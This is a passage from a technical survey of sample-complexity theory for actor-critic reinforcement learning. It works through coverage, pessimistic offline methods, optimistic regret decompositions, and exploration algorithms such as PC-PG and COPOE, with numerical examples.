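ε_bias, which is zero in a linear MDP, is the transfer error: the error of the best linear critic where the comparator goes.

The resulting sample counts are polynomial but very large. With κ = 10, reducing the estimation term to ½ requires an ε_stat of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.001 on a value scale of 0 to 10. In the paper's bound for gradient descent, ε_stat shrinks only as 1/√N, so N grows as 1/ε⁴ and the total number of transitions as 1/ε⁶, which comes to 6 × 10²⁵ in this example. Under further conditions, least squares gives an ε_stat of order d/N, which reduces the total to order 1/ε⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴ transitions if we ignore constants. The corresponding figure for LSVI-UCB is 10⁸, and it needs no special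 starting distribution. Coverage therefore makes exploration unnecessary, but the sample bound from this proof is much larger than the one for LSVI-UCB.

If every episode starts in s₁, κ can be infinite. The analysis would also work if the data from the successive policies covered the comparator, but in the chain, data from the uniform policy give κ = 4⁹. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) removes the coverage assumption by building a policy cover, a mixture of the policies found so far that serves as a wide starting distribution.

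### Earlier rates for actor-critic methods

Some papers report much better exponents for actor-critic methods that don't explore. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first convergence rates for an actor that follows the policy gradient with a learned critic. Their rates range from 1/ε² with finitely many states and actions to 1/ε⁴ for a standard critic in continuous spaces.

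But ε in these rates is the squared length of the gradient rather than the shortfall in return. In the chain, the uniform policy's squared gradient length is 7 × 10⁻¹², so the policy meets any reasonable target before the first update. The rates also count only actor updates. The critic takes about k steps before the kth actor update, so 10,000 actor updates need about 50 million critic steps, and a rate of 1/ε² in updates becomes 1/ε⁴ in samples.

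Kumar and colleagues tested three critics on a task in which an agent steers around an obstacle. The one that converged fastest reached a worse stationary point than the other two. This is a single small experiment, but it illustrates why the rate of convergence to a stationary point is weak evidence of how good the final policy is.

Their proofs also assume that the critic's samples are independent draws from the current policy's long-run distribution. Real transitions are correlated, and analysing them requires mixing conditions, under which the starting state soon has little effect on the distribution of the current state. But mixing does not ensure coverage. In the finite case, the critic's error bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, which must be positive. For the uniform policy in the chain with one-hot features, that eigenvalue is less than one millionth.

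Later work showed that the actor can improve in far fewer updates. Alfano and Rebeschini (2022), in *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization*, analyse NPG for policies that are a softmax of linear functions. With step sizes that grow geometrically, NPG converges linearly, meaning that each update shrinks the shortfall by a constant factor. If each update removed a tenth of the shortfall, going from 10 to 1 would take 22 updates. The shortfall stops shrinking at a level that depends on the critic's estimation error, its bias and the condition number of the feature covariance. Using fewer updates saves computation and may save samples, but it does not produce data from states that the agent never reaches.

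### Fixed data and estimates that err low

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot play more episodes. Optimism is then harmful because no new data will correct an inflated estimate. Even an unadjusted critic is risky, since an actor that favors actions with high estimates tends to select those whose estimates are too high by chance.

Suppose the dataset contains one move 99 times and another 3 times, with fitted values of 6 and 8. An actor that uses these values directly favors the rare move. With β = 10 and λ = 1, the bonuses are again 1 and 5. Subtracting them instead of adding them, which is called pessimism, gives 5 and 3, so the actor favors the well-tested move.

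Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a pessimistic actor-critic method called PACLE. Its critic does not subtract a bonus. For each policy, it looks for the weights that make the policy's estimated return from s₁ as low as possible, while keeping the weights at each step close to their least-squares value ŵₕ:

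(wₕ − ŵₕ)ᵀ Λₕ (wₕ − ŵₕ) ≤ α²

Λₕ is the matrix from the elliptical bonus, so the weights can move further in directions with little data. The problem is convex, so standard solvers can handle it. The critic stays exactly linear because there is no square-root bonus, so the actor can add each new weight vector to its parameters and store only d numbers per step instead of a list of all past critics. The method also works outside linear MDPs, as long as the Bellman operator for each softmax policy maps linear functions to linear functions.

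With values scaled to at most 1, the policy π̂ that PACLE returns after K updates satisfies, with high probability and for every comparator π at once,

V^π(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2α Σₕ √(φ̄ₕᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ̄ₕ) + 4H √(log A / K)

Here α is of order √d, and φ̄ₕ is the comparator's average feature vector at step h. Reducing the term with K takes only more computation, because every update reuses the same data. The other term measures coverage of the comparator.

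Coverage of a single policy is enough because the estimates err low. Write V̲ for the low estimate and split the shortfall into three parts:

V^π − V^π̂ = (V^π − V̲^π) + (V̲^π − V̲^π̂) + (V̲^π̂ − V^π̂)

The last bracket is at most zero because V̲ is an underestimate. The middle one is small because the actor maximises V̲, though the proof is more careful because the critic changes with each policy. That leaves the amount by which the critic underestimates the comparator, which depends only on data about the comparator. If the estimates could be too high, the last bracket could be large for whichever policy the actor chose. A guarantee would then need data on every policy the actor might choose, which is why older analyses assumed concentrability.

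For a rough count, suppose the data contain n transitions per step, spread evenly over ten one-hot features, and the comparator visits those features evenly too. The square root is then about 1/√n. On this scale the target ε = 1 becomes 0.1, and allowing half of that for the coverage term gives n ≈ 1.6 million, or 16 million transitions in all. If the comparator always uses one feature, the count is ten times as high. If that feature never appears in the data, the bound is useless for this comparator. A policy that avoids the feature and scores only 0.3 points less can then serve as the comparator instead, and PACLE will do nearly as well as that policy.

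Zanette and colleagues also prove that there are linear MDPs and datasets on which no method can improve on the coverage term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. This result applies once the dataset has at least 2d³H³ transitions, which is 2 million in the example.

None of this helps an agent that has to collect its own data. Xie and colleagues point out that every MDP has a distribution that covers its optimal policy, namely the distribution of that policy's own visits, so the existence of such a distribution doesn't indicate how hard exploration is. They also construct MDPs with two actions in which some distribution covers the Bellman errors of all candidate value functions. That condition is enough for offline learning, but every online algorithm in these MDPs needs a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the horizon if the coverage coefficient and the number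 of states are large enough.

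## How do optimism and a linear critic lead to a bound?

An optimistic agent does not need a coverage assumption because its shortfall splits into parts, none of which requires data from the optimal policy. Cai and colleagues gave an early version of this argument. Lin and colleagues build on it, as does *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhong and Zhang, 2023). The agent learns in a finite-horizon linear MDP, in the rounds described earlier, with the elliptical bonus and the NPG update.

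### Splitting the regret

In round k the critic Q̄ evaluates the policy πₖ, so V̄ₕ(s) = Σₐ πₖ(a|s) Q̄ₕ(s,a). Its Bellman error is the amount by which it violates the Bellman equation:

ξₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)] − Q̄ₕ(s,a)

If ξ is negative, the estimate for (s,a) is higher than the reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state.

Now compare the critic with the true value of any policy π. If we add and subtract Σₐ π(a|s) Q̄ₕ(s,a), the difference is

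Vₕ^π(s) − V̄ₕ(s) = Σₐ [π(a|s) − πₖ(a|s)] Q̄ₕ(s,a) + Σₐ π(a|s) [Qₕ^π(s,a) − Q̄ₕ(s,a)]

By the Bellman equation for π and the definition of ξ, the last bracket equals

Qₕ^π(s,a) − Q̄ₕ(s,a) = ξₕ(s,a) + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) − V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)]

The difference at step h is therefore two local terms plus the expected difference at step h + 1. Repeating the substitution until the episode ends, where both values are 0, gives the value-difference identity:

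V₁^π(s₁) − V̄₁(s₁) = E_π Σₕ { Σₐ [π(a|sₕ) − πₖ(a|sₕ)] Q̄ₕ(sₕ,a) + ξₕ(sₕ,aₕ) }

where E_π averages over the trajectories of π. Apply it once with π = π* and once with π = πₖ. In the second case the difference between the policies vanishes and only the Bellman errors remain. Subtracting the second equation from the first and adding up K rounds gives

regret = (I) + (II) + (III)

(I) = Σₖ E_π* Σₕ Σₐ [π*(a|sₕ) − πₖ(a|sₕ)] Q̄ₖ,ₕ(sₕ,a)

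(II) = Σₖ E_π* Σₕ ξₖ,ₕ(sₕ,aₕ)

(III) = Σₖ E_πₖ Σₕ [−ξₖ,ₕ(sₕ,aₕ)]

Term (I) is the actor's regret if we treat its critics' estimates as correct. Term (II) is the Bellman error along the comparator's path, and term (III) is the negative Bellman error along the learner's path.

A one-step game shows how the three terms add up. Suppose two moves have rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the critic's estimates are 0.7 and 0.9, and the actor plays each move half the time. The first move is best, and the actor's expected return is 0.5, so its shortfall is 0.1. By the critic's estimates, the first move is worth 0.7 and the actor's mixture 0.8, so (I) is −0.1. The Bellman error of the first move is 0.6 − 0.7, so (II) is also −0.1. The critic overestimates the two moves by 0.1 and 0.5, so (III) is the average, 0.3. The three terms sum to 0.1, which equals the shortfall.

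The identity holds for any critic, since nothing so far has used linearity or optimism. With exact values, every ξ is 0 and the identity reduces to the performance difference lemma.

### The actor's regret against its own critics

Term (I) averages over states that the comparator visits, which the agent may never have visited. The average is still bounded, because the actor's formula defines a policy in every state and the bound holds in each state separately.

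Take one state and one step. Write pₖ(a) for the actor's probabilities there, qₖ(a) for the critic's estimates, which lie between 0 and H, and u(a) for the comparator's probabilities. The NPG update is pₖ₊₁(a) = pₖ(a) exp(ηqₖ(a))/Zₖ, so

log(pₖ₊₁(a)/pₖ(a)) = ηqₖ(a) − log Zₖ

Averaging both sides over u, and then over pₖ₊₁, gives two equations:

KL(u‖pₖ) − KL(u‖pₖ₊₁) = η Σₐ u(a)qₖ(a) − log Zₖ

KL(pₖ₊₁‖pₖ) = η Σₐ pₖ₊₁(a)qₖ(a) − log Zₖ

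Let x be the total absolute change in the probabilities, Σₐ |pₖ₊₁(a) − pₖ(a)|. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(pₖ₊₁‖pₖ) is at least x²/2. The second equation then gives

log Zₖ − η Σₐ pₖ(a)qₖ(a) ≤ ηHx − x²/2 ≤ η²H²/2

since ηHx − x²/2 is largest at x = ηH. Substituting this into the first equation yields the one-step bound:

η Σₐ [u(a) − pₖ(a)] qₖ(a) ≤ KL(u‖pₖ) − KL(u‖pₖ₊₁) + η²H²/2

When we add up K rounds, the KL terms cancel in pairs except for the first and the last. The last is not positive, and the first is at most log A because the actor starts from the uniform policy. Dividing by η leaves

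log A/η + ηH²K/2

This is smallest at η = √(2 log A/(KH²)), where it equals H√(2K log A). There are H steps, so

(I) ≤ H²√(2K log A)

Researchers call this the mirror-descent bound, after the family of optimisation methods to which the update belongs.

For the average of (I) over the rounds to be at most ε, the number of updates must satisfy K ≥ 2H⁴ log A/ε². In the running example this is 2 × 10⁴ × 1.386, or about 28,000 updates, which is twice the earlier figure of 14,000 because that figure left out the constant 2. The step size is ε/H³ = 0.001. The constant depends partly on the method of proof. Hoeffding's lemma, a sharper inequality for log Zₖ, replaces η²H²/2 with η²H²/8 and reduces the count to about 7,000.

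The figure of 28,000 comes from the divergence KL(u‖pₖ), which starts at no more than 1.386 and cannot be negative. Suppose that by the critics' estimates the comparator is better than the actor by 0.1 at each of the ten steps, or 1 in total. Each update then lowers the divergence by at least 0.001 × 0.1 − 0.00005 = 0.00005, so this gap can last for at most about 1.386 / 0.00005 ≈ 28,000 updates.

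The derivation does not depend on how the critics were produced or whether they are accurate. Cai and colleagues use this to let an adversary choose a new reward function for every episode, provided that the agent sees the whole function afterwards. Their regret bound, measured against the best single policy in hindsight, is the same as for fixed rewards.

### What optimism contributes

An agent without a bonus fails because of term (II). In the ten-move chain from the discussion of coverage, the critic's estimates are 0 everywhere until the first success, so the actor has no regret by those estimates and (I) is 0. But the last move of the winning sequence has a reward of 1 and an estimate of 0, so its Bellman error is 1. The comparator makes that move in every episode, so (II) is 1 per round and accounts for practically the whole shortfall.

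A bonus fixes the sign of this term. Let T = rₕ(s,a) + E[V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)] be the quantity that the regression tries to estimate, and suppose that the regression error |φ·ŵₕ − T| is at most the bonus b. Then

T ≤ φ·ŵₕ + b ≤ T + 2b

The critic also cuts its estimates off, which could in principle push them back below T. The proof avoids this by setting the cut-off at step h to H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay. T cannot exceed that amount, so the cut-off never takes the estimate below T. With a cut-off of H at every step, T could be as high as H + 1 and the argument would break down. The result is

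−2b(s,a) ≤ ξₕ(s,a) ≤ 0 for every state and action

Every summand in (II) is therefore at most 0, and so is (II). This holds even in states the agent has never visited, because the bonus is large there. The critic's error in states the comparator visits can be arbitrarily large as long as it is an overestimate, so the proof needs no condition number κ to limit it.

With optimism, the remaining error in the bound is along the learner's path, where an agent that plays its own episodes collects data, rather than along the comparator's path, as it is with pessimism.

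With π = πₖ, the identity shows that V̄₁(s₁) is at least the true value of the current policy, though it may be below the value of the best policy. This optimism is weaker than that of the value-based LSVI-UCB, whose estimates are, with high probability, at least the optimal values. An actor-critic method needs only the one-step inequality ξ ≤ 0.

### The bonuses along the learner's path

Since −ξ is at most 2b, term (III) is at most twice the expected sum of bonuses along the learner's own trajectories. The off-policy agent considered here adds one trajectory per round.

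Start with a single feature (d = 1) that always equals 1, and λ = 1. Before round k the agent has k − 1 observations at each step, so Λ = k and the bonus is β/√k. Because 1/√k is at most the integral of 1/√x from k − 1 to k,

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K ≤ 2√K

For K = 10,000 the sum is 198.5, so the average bonus has fallen to about 0.02β. The total bonus grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which is enough for the proof.

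If the feature varies between −1 and 1, let Λₖ = 1 + φ₁² + … + φₖ² and yₖ = φₖ²/Λₖ₋₁. The bonus in round k is β√yₖ. Each observation multiplies Λ by exactly 1 + yₖ, and yₖ ≤ 2 log(1 + yₖ) for yₖ between 0 and 1, so

y₁ + … + y_K ≤ 2 log Λ_K ≤ 2 log(1 + K)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the √yₖ by √(2K log(1 + K)). A large bonus makes Λ grow by a large factor, and Λ cannot exceed 1 + K, so large bonuses must be rare.

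With d features the determinant of Λ takes over the role of Λ, since each observation multiplies it by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The elliptical potential lemma is the result:

Σₖ √(φₖᵀ Λₖ₋₁⁻¹ φₖ) ≤ √(2dK log(1 + K/d))

The extra √d is easy to explain in the one-hot case. If K visits are spread evenly over d features, each feature's sum is at most 2√(K/d), so the d sums total at most 2√(dK).

The lemma covers the pairs that the learner visited, while (III) takes expectations over the pairs that πₖ might have visited. Lin and colleagues bound the difference with the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms can drift from 0 when each term has mean zero given the earlier ones. With probability 1 − δ, the correction to the summed bonuses is at most H√(2K log(1/δ)) before multiplying by β.

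Summed over the H steps, (III) is at most βH√(dK), omitting constants and logarithms. If β is of order dH, as for LSVI-UCB, this bound becomes √(d³H⁴K). The average over rounds is then below ε after d³H⁴/ε² rounds, which matches the benchmark from value-based methods and is 10⁷ in the example. Exploration therefore needs far more rounds than the actor, which needs 28,000.

### A bonus for values that depend on the same data

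One assumption is still open: that the bonus is at least as large as the regression error. This is the hard part of the proof. Apart from a small contribution from λ, the regression error at a pair with features φ is

φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢnᵢ, where nᵢ = V̄ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′) − E[V̄ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′)]

The sum runs over the stored transitions, and nᵢ is the noise in the i-th target. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the error is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) times the Λ⁻¹-norm of Σᵢ φᵢnᵢ. The first factor is the elliptical bonus without its constant β, which is why the bonus has that form. β must be at least as large as the second factor.

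If V̄ₕ₊₁ were chosen in advance, the noise terms would average out and β of order H√d would be enough. But the agent computes V̄ₕ₊₁ from the same trajectories, by regression at the later steps, so V̄ₕ₊₁ may happen to be a function for which the noise is high.

Plain averages illustrate the effect. Suppose a function of the next state is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.5, so it is usually within 1 of the true mean. But if the agent keeps the highest of 1,000 independent averages like this, its estimate will typically be about 1.6 too high.

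The remedy is a uniform bound, which limits the error for every function that the algorithm could produce. There are infinitely many such functions, so the proof selects a finite set such that every possible function is close to a member of the set. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number 𝒩, and β has to grow to about H√(d + log 𝒩). For a greedy method, d weights and a d × d matrix describe the critic, and the value function is the critic's maximum over actions. Log 𝒩 is then of order d², so β is of order dH.

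In an actor-critic method, V̄ depends on both the critic and the policy, and the policy depends on all the earlier critics. Zhong and Zhang point out that log 𝒩 can then grow in proportion to the number of updates. With one update per episode, β would grow like √K and (III) in proportion to K, which would make the bound useless. It took several more papers to solve this problem.

Cai and colleagues had the same problem. In their acknowledgements, they thank three researchers for pointing out an issue with the covering number in the first version of the paper, and the corrected version assumes a linear mixture MDP instead. In that model, the unknown parameters are the same for every value function, so the regression can pair each past episode with the value function computed before that episode's outcomes were known. No uniform bound is needed, so β of order H√d is enough, and the three terms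 give d²H⁴/ε² episodes, or 10⁶ in the example.

Using on-policy data also avoids having to cover the policies in the uniform bound, because the policy is already fixed when the agent collects a new batch. The bound then only has to cover the critics, and Lin and colleagues obtain β of order dH with the elliptical bonus.

### Why the actor moves slowly

In a greedy value-based method, (I) is at most 0 because the method computes the critic first and then picks the action with the highest estimate, so no comparator can do better under those estimates. An actor-critic method chooses the policy πₖ first and computes the critic that evaluates it only after running it. A policy that was ideal under the previous critic may be poor under the new one.

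Suppose the first move offers two options worth 6 and 4, and an on-policy agent always switches entirely to the option with the higher estimate. If it has just played only the first option, a large batch gives an estimate close to 6 for that option. The second option has no data, so its bonus raises its estimate to the cut-off of 10. The agent switches to the second option, learns that it is worth 4, and now has no data on the first. It keeps alternating, with an average shortfall of 1, and larger batches do not help. An actor that takes small steps keeps playing both options, so both estimates become accurate before it commits to either.

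The bound on (I) reflects this, since ηH²K/2 grows without limit as the step size η grows. Cai and colleagues describe the small steps as "conservatively" greedy and ask whether they waste samples. With exact values, small steps waste updates, because a fully greedy actor reaches the optimal policy within H = 10 updates instead of 28,000. With estimated values, the loss is small for an agent that keeps its data, because it needs many more episodes for exploration anyway.

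Keeping each policy for longer does not reduce the number of updates needed. Zhong and Zhang's algorithm keeps each policy for B episodes, which increases the bound on (I) by a factor of √B. The agent in the example would still need about 28,000 updates, with B episodes between updates.

With a slow actor, a purely on-policy agent needs many episodes because it collects a fresh batch for every update. With N trajectories per batch, the average of (III) is about βH√(d/N), so N has to be of order d³H⁴/ε². The total is 28,000 batches of 10⁷ episodes, or about 3 × 10¹¹ episodes.

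However, data also stay useful for longer when the policy changes slowly. One update changes the probability of an action by a factor of at most exp(ηH), so m updates change the probability of a whole trajectory by a factor of at most exp(mηH²). If m is 1/(ηH²) = H/ε, this bound is e, about 2.7, and the batch still represents the current policy reasonably well. In the example, the algorithm can use each batch for ten updates. Liu and colleagues reuse batches in this way to reduce their sample count's dependence on the target error from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³.

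## What happens when the critic cannot represent the true values?

The proofs so far assume a linear MDP, in which some linear function is the right answer to every regression. Suppose the ten features leave something out, so that two positions in the game have the same features but different values. The critic then has an error that no amount of data removes. The bonus doesn't cover this error because it only reflects how much data the agent has. Researchers call this problem misspecification.

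One remedy is to assume that the error is at most ζ at every state-action pair and add ζ to the bonus, which keeps the estimates optimistic. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) does this for one-step problems, where ζ must hold for every action. In a game with billions of positions, ζ must cover the largest error at any of them, so a single position that the critic represents badly can make the guarantee useless, even if no sensible player ever reaches it.

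### Transfer error

The transfer error ε_bias, which already appeared in the NPG guarantee without a bonus, is an average instead of a maximum. Agarwal and colleagues adapt it to an agent that explores, using their algorithm PC-PG (Policy Cover-Policy Gradient). At any point in the run, the agent has its policy cover (the mixture of past policies), a bonus function b and a current policy πₖ to evaluate. The critic's target is

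f(s,a) = Q^πₖ(s,a; r + b) − b(s,a)

This is the value of the pair when bonuses count as rewards, minus the bonus for the pair itself. To define the transfer error, first fit the best linear critic on the cover:

w* = the w with ‖w‖ ≤ W that minimises the average of [φ(s,a)·w − f(s,a)]² over the cover's visits

Then measure the error of the same w* where the comparator goes:

transfer error = the average of [φ(s,a)·w* − f(s,a)]² over the comparator's states, with uniformly random actions

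The assumption is that the transfer error is at most ε_bias for every critic the algorithm fits. It includes no sampling error, because w* is the fit that unlimited data would give.

Suppose the features only sort positions into groups, so the critic has to give every position in a group the same value. If half the positions in one group are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the critic's error is at least 5 for at least one of them. But this group adds nothing to the transfer error if the comparator never enters it.

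The transfer error can also be much larger than the error on the data. Suppose the cover visits 100 positions of another group equally often. Of these, 99 are worth 5 and one is worth 6, and the comparator visits only the one worth 6. The best single value is 5.01, which has a mean squared error of about 0.01 on the cover but a transfer error of 0.98. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the ratio of the transfer error to the error on the data cannot exceed the largest ratio of the comparator's visit frequency to the data's, which is 100 here.

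### How PC-PG works

PC-PG runs in J stages, each with K actor updates. At the start of each stage, the agent measures what the cover has explored by estimating, for each past policy, the average of φφᵀ over that policy's visits. It adds these matrices to the identity to get Λ. A state-action pair is known if φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is below a threshold c, and a state is known if all its actions are.

The bonus is 1/(1−γ) for an unknown pair and 0 for a known pair. In the running example, 1/(1−γ) is 10, which is the largest total reward possible in a game.

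Training the critic requires episodes that start from the cover, but the agent can only start in s₁. It therefore picks a past policy at random, follows it for a random number of steps, and then switches to the current actor. From then on, each step ends the episode with probability 1−γ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards and bonuses equals the discounted value. This sum, called a Monte Carlo return, uses no estimate of any later state's value.

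The agent subtracts the starting pair's bonus from each return before the regression, because no linear function could reproduce a bonus that jumps from 0 to 10. It adds the bonus back afterwards, so the critic is φ·ŵ + b. Without the starting pair's bonus, the mean return is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], which is linear in φ in a linear MDP, even though V includes bonuses.

The actor then makes an NPG update only in known states. In any other state, it chooses uniformly among the unknown actions. After K updates, the algorithm adds the best of the resulting policies to the cover and begins the next stage.

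Each new policy either reaches unknown pairs, which enlarges Λ in new directions, or stays in known pairs. An elliptical potential argument bounds the sum, over all stages, of the probabilities of being in an unknown pair by about 2d log(J)/c. With enough stages, most policies therefore collect hardly any bonus, so their scores in the bonus problem are close to their real scores. The best possible score in the bonus problem is at least the comparator's real score, so a policy that nearly solves the bonus problem without collecting bonuses is nearly as good as the comparator.

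This is also why the critic needs to be accurate only in known states that the comparator visits. In an unknown state, the actor's bonus alone is worth as much as any real continuation, so the comparator has no advantage there. In a known state, the cover has enough data in the relevant feature directions to keep the sampling error small, which removes the need for the condition number κ. The error that remains comes from the critic's misfit to the true values, and it is bounded by ε_bias.

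Agarwal and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of PC-PG on a pair of combination locks. The first move selects a lock, and at each of the following H steps nine of the ten moves lead to a dead end. Each correct move carries a penalty of 1/H, which discourages the agent from continuing, and the rewards at the ends of the two locks are 5 and 2. With H = 15, PC-PG succeeded in all 20 runs and PPO in none. PPO with random network distillation, a popular exploration bonus, succeeded in 55%. It often reached the end of one lock, after which its policy became almost deterministic and it stopped trying the other. PC-PG avoids this problem by keeping its old policies and starting from them again. The experiment supports the use of a cover, though it does not test robustness to a poor critic.

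### The guarantee and its floor

With probability at least 1 − δ, PC-PG returns a policy whose shortfall against the comparator is at most

ε + √(2A·ε_bias)/(1−γ)

after a number of samples that is polynomial in d, W, 1/(1−γ), 1/ε, log A and log(1/δ). The comparator can be any policy, and in a linear MDP only ε remains.

The second term comes from a short calculation. Let e(s,a) be the misfit φ(s,a)·w* − f(s,a). The actor's analysis compares the value of the comparator's actions with that of its own, and the misfit distorts this comparison by

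Σₐ [π*(a|s) − πₖ(a|s)] e(s,a)

The squared differences between two probability distributions sum to at most 2. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the distortion in a state is at most √2 times the square root of Σₐ e(s,a)², which equals √(2A) times the root-mean-square misfit over the A actions. Its average over the comparator's states is at most √(2A·ε_bias), and applying the performance difference lemma multiplies this bound by 1/(1−γ).

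With A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε_bias = 0.0001, the floor is

√(2 × 4 × 0.0001) / 0.1 ≈ 0.28

A typical misfit of 0.01 can thus lower the actor's score by up to 0.28 points per game. The detailed theorem in Agarwal and colleagues' appendix gives a larger bound, 2√(A·ε_bias)/(1−γ), or 0.40, because its proof bounds the errors for the comparator's actions and the actor's actions separately. The calculation above shows that the smaller constant is also correct.

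More data cannot lower the floor, because w* is already the fit for unlimited data. Extra samples move ŵ towards w*, and extra updates and stages reduce ε, but w* is still inaccurate in the comparator's states. Only better features, or a comparator that stays where the features are good, can lower the floor. To keep the floor below 1 in the running example, ε_bias has to be below 0.00125, which corresponds to a typical misfit of about 0.035. The floor is only an upper bound on the loss from misfit, and the actual loss may be much smaller if the misfit is similar for all actions in a state.

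### Monte Carlo returns against Bellman backups

State aggregation, the grouping of positions used in the example above, shows what the average buys. Let e(z) be the largest disagreement between two state-action pairs in group z, either in their rewards or in their next-state probabilities (the sum of absolute differences). For PC-PG, Agarwal and colleagues prove a shortfall of at most

ε + 2 · (average over the comparator's states of the largest e among the actions) / (1−γ)³

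with a sample count that is polynomial in the number of groups. They give the standard result for Q-learning and for methods with confidence bounds as an extra error of max e/(1−γ)². The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) for PC-PG arises because the bonus can raise the reward at a single step to 1/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, PC-PG multiplies the average disagreement by 2,000, while the standard result multiplies the maximum by 100, so PC-PG's bound is better only if the average is less than a twentieth of the maximum. Suppose one group has a disagreement of 0.1, the comparator is in that group 0.1% of the time, and all other groups are perfect. Then PC-PG's floor is 0.2 and the standard bound is 10, the full range of scores. But if every group has a disagreement of 0.001, PC-PG's floor is 2 and the standard bound is 0.1.

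An older paper on grouped states suggests that the advantage of policy gradient does not depend only on how one measures the error. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) shows that if action values in the same group differ by at most some amount, a policy gradient method converges to a policy whose regret per period is at most that amount. With the same groups, approximate value iteration and approximate policy iteration can have regret 1/(1−γ) times as large, a factor of 10 in the example.

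The difference comes from the critic's targets. LSVI-UCB and the critics in the previous section learn from Bellman backups, whose targets include the estimated value of the next state, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for the states before it. A Monte Carlo return contains only rewards that the agent received.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the first move is left or right. Moving left gives a reward of ½ and leads to an end state where nothing more happens. Moving right leads into a binary tree of depth H. The two first moves and the end state have one feature each, and the features inside the tree are orthogonal to these three but otherwise arbitrary. A linear MDP would need a dimension of order 2^H to describe the tree, and the critic's error inside the tree can be arbitrarily large.

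Suppose the comparator is the policy that goes left. Its transfer error is 0 because the three separate weights can always match the three values it needs without affecting the fit inside the tree. PC-PG is therefore guaranteed to earn at least ½ − ε with a polynomial number of samples. It may still play badly inside the tree and miss a better prize there, but it estimates the value of moving right from complete games, so that estimate reflects how little its own play in the tree earns.

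Now suppose the tree is really worth 0.3, but a poor fit gives the first position inside it an estimated value of 0.7. A method based on Bellman backups copies the 0.7 into the weight for "right", which has its own feature and so fits this wrong target perfectly. The method then prefers right to left, and more visits to that first move do not correct the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues argue that existing analyses cannot rule out this failure, because the errors in the tree need not be underestimates, but they do not prove that every such method fails on this game.

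The orthogonal features also matter, because if positions in the tree shared features with the left-hand path, a bad fit in the tree could spoil the estimates along that path even with Monte Carlo returns.

### From ε⁻¹¹ to ε⁻³

PC-PG's main weakness is its sample count. For d features, and without constants and most logarithms, the bound is

d³W⁸ log A / ((1−γ)¹⁵ε¹¹)

Bonuses can raise values to 1/(1−γ)² = 100, so W is also about 100. With ε = 1, the formula gives roughly 10³⁴ samples. Halving ε multiplies the count by 2,048.

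Much of this comes from the all-or-nothing bonus. Once a pair is known, the agent has no further incentive to explore it, so any remaining uncertainty adds directly to the final error. The proof therefore needs a tiny threshold, c = ε²(1−γ)²/(4W²), which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the example. With one-hot features, a pair becomes known only when its visit probabilities, summed over the stages, reach about 4 million. The number of stages is then of order 1/ε³. Each stage needs about 1/ε² updates, and each update needs about 1/ε⁶ new trajectories, because the critic's mean squared error must be of order ε³ and the proof only guarantees that it shrinks as 1/√N with N trajectories.

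*Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021) reduces the total number of samples to d³/((1−γ)¹³ε³). Its algorithm, COPOE, keeps the cover, the restricted NPG update and the Monte Carlo critic, but changes the bonus and the use of data.

**The half-bonus.** COPOE gives known pairs the elliptical bonus, which shrinks gradually, and unknown pairs a bonus of 3/(1−γ). As in PC-PG, it subtracts the whole bonus b before the regression, but in known states it adds back only half:

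Q̂(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ŵ + b(s,a)/2

The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, φ·ŵ is within b/2 of φ·w*. It follows that

φ·w* ≤ Q̂ ≤ φ·w* + b

In a linear MDP, the right-hand side is the true value in the bonus problem. The left-hand side is that value without the first bonus, and it is still at least the value under the real rewards. The critic therefore overestimates the value in the real problem and underestimates it in the bonus problem, which is why the title includes "cautiously optimistic".

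To see what this saves, let Q be the value in the bonus problem, a* the comparator's action and Q(π) the average over the actor's actions. In a known state,

Q(a*) − Q(π) = [Q(a*) − Q̂(a*)] + [Q̂(a*) − Q̂(π)] + [Q̂(π) − Q(π)]

The last bracket is at most 0 because Q̂ is an underestimate, as in the offline method PACLE. The middle bracket is the actor's regret against its own critics, which the mirror-descent bound controls. The first bracket is at most b(a*). The comparator also collects this bonus on top of its real score in the bonus problem, so the two amounts cancel. Only the bonus along the learner's own path remains. PC-PG's critic can err in either direction, so its proof requires a small sampling error at every known pair. According to Zanette and colleagues, the one-sided error saves a factor of 1/ε.

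COPOE solves fewer bonus problems than PC-PG, which solves a new one in every stage, even if the bonus has barely changed. COPOE adds one new feature vector to Λ per round, but it rebuilds the problem only when the determinant of Λ has doubled, and it keeps the same policy between rebuilds. In the example, COPOE runs for J = d²/((1−γ)⁸ε²) = 10¹⁰ rounds, but the determinant can double at most about d log₂(1 + J/d²) ≈ 266 times, so the agent solves about that many policy problems instead of 10 billion.

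**Reweighted trajectories.** A Monte Carlo return describes only the policy that produced it, so PC-PG collects new trajectories after every actor update. COPOE keeps a batch for a while and multiplies each return by

the product over later steps of πₖ(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

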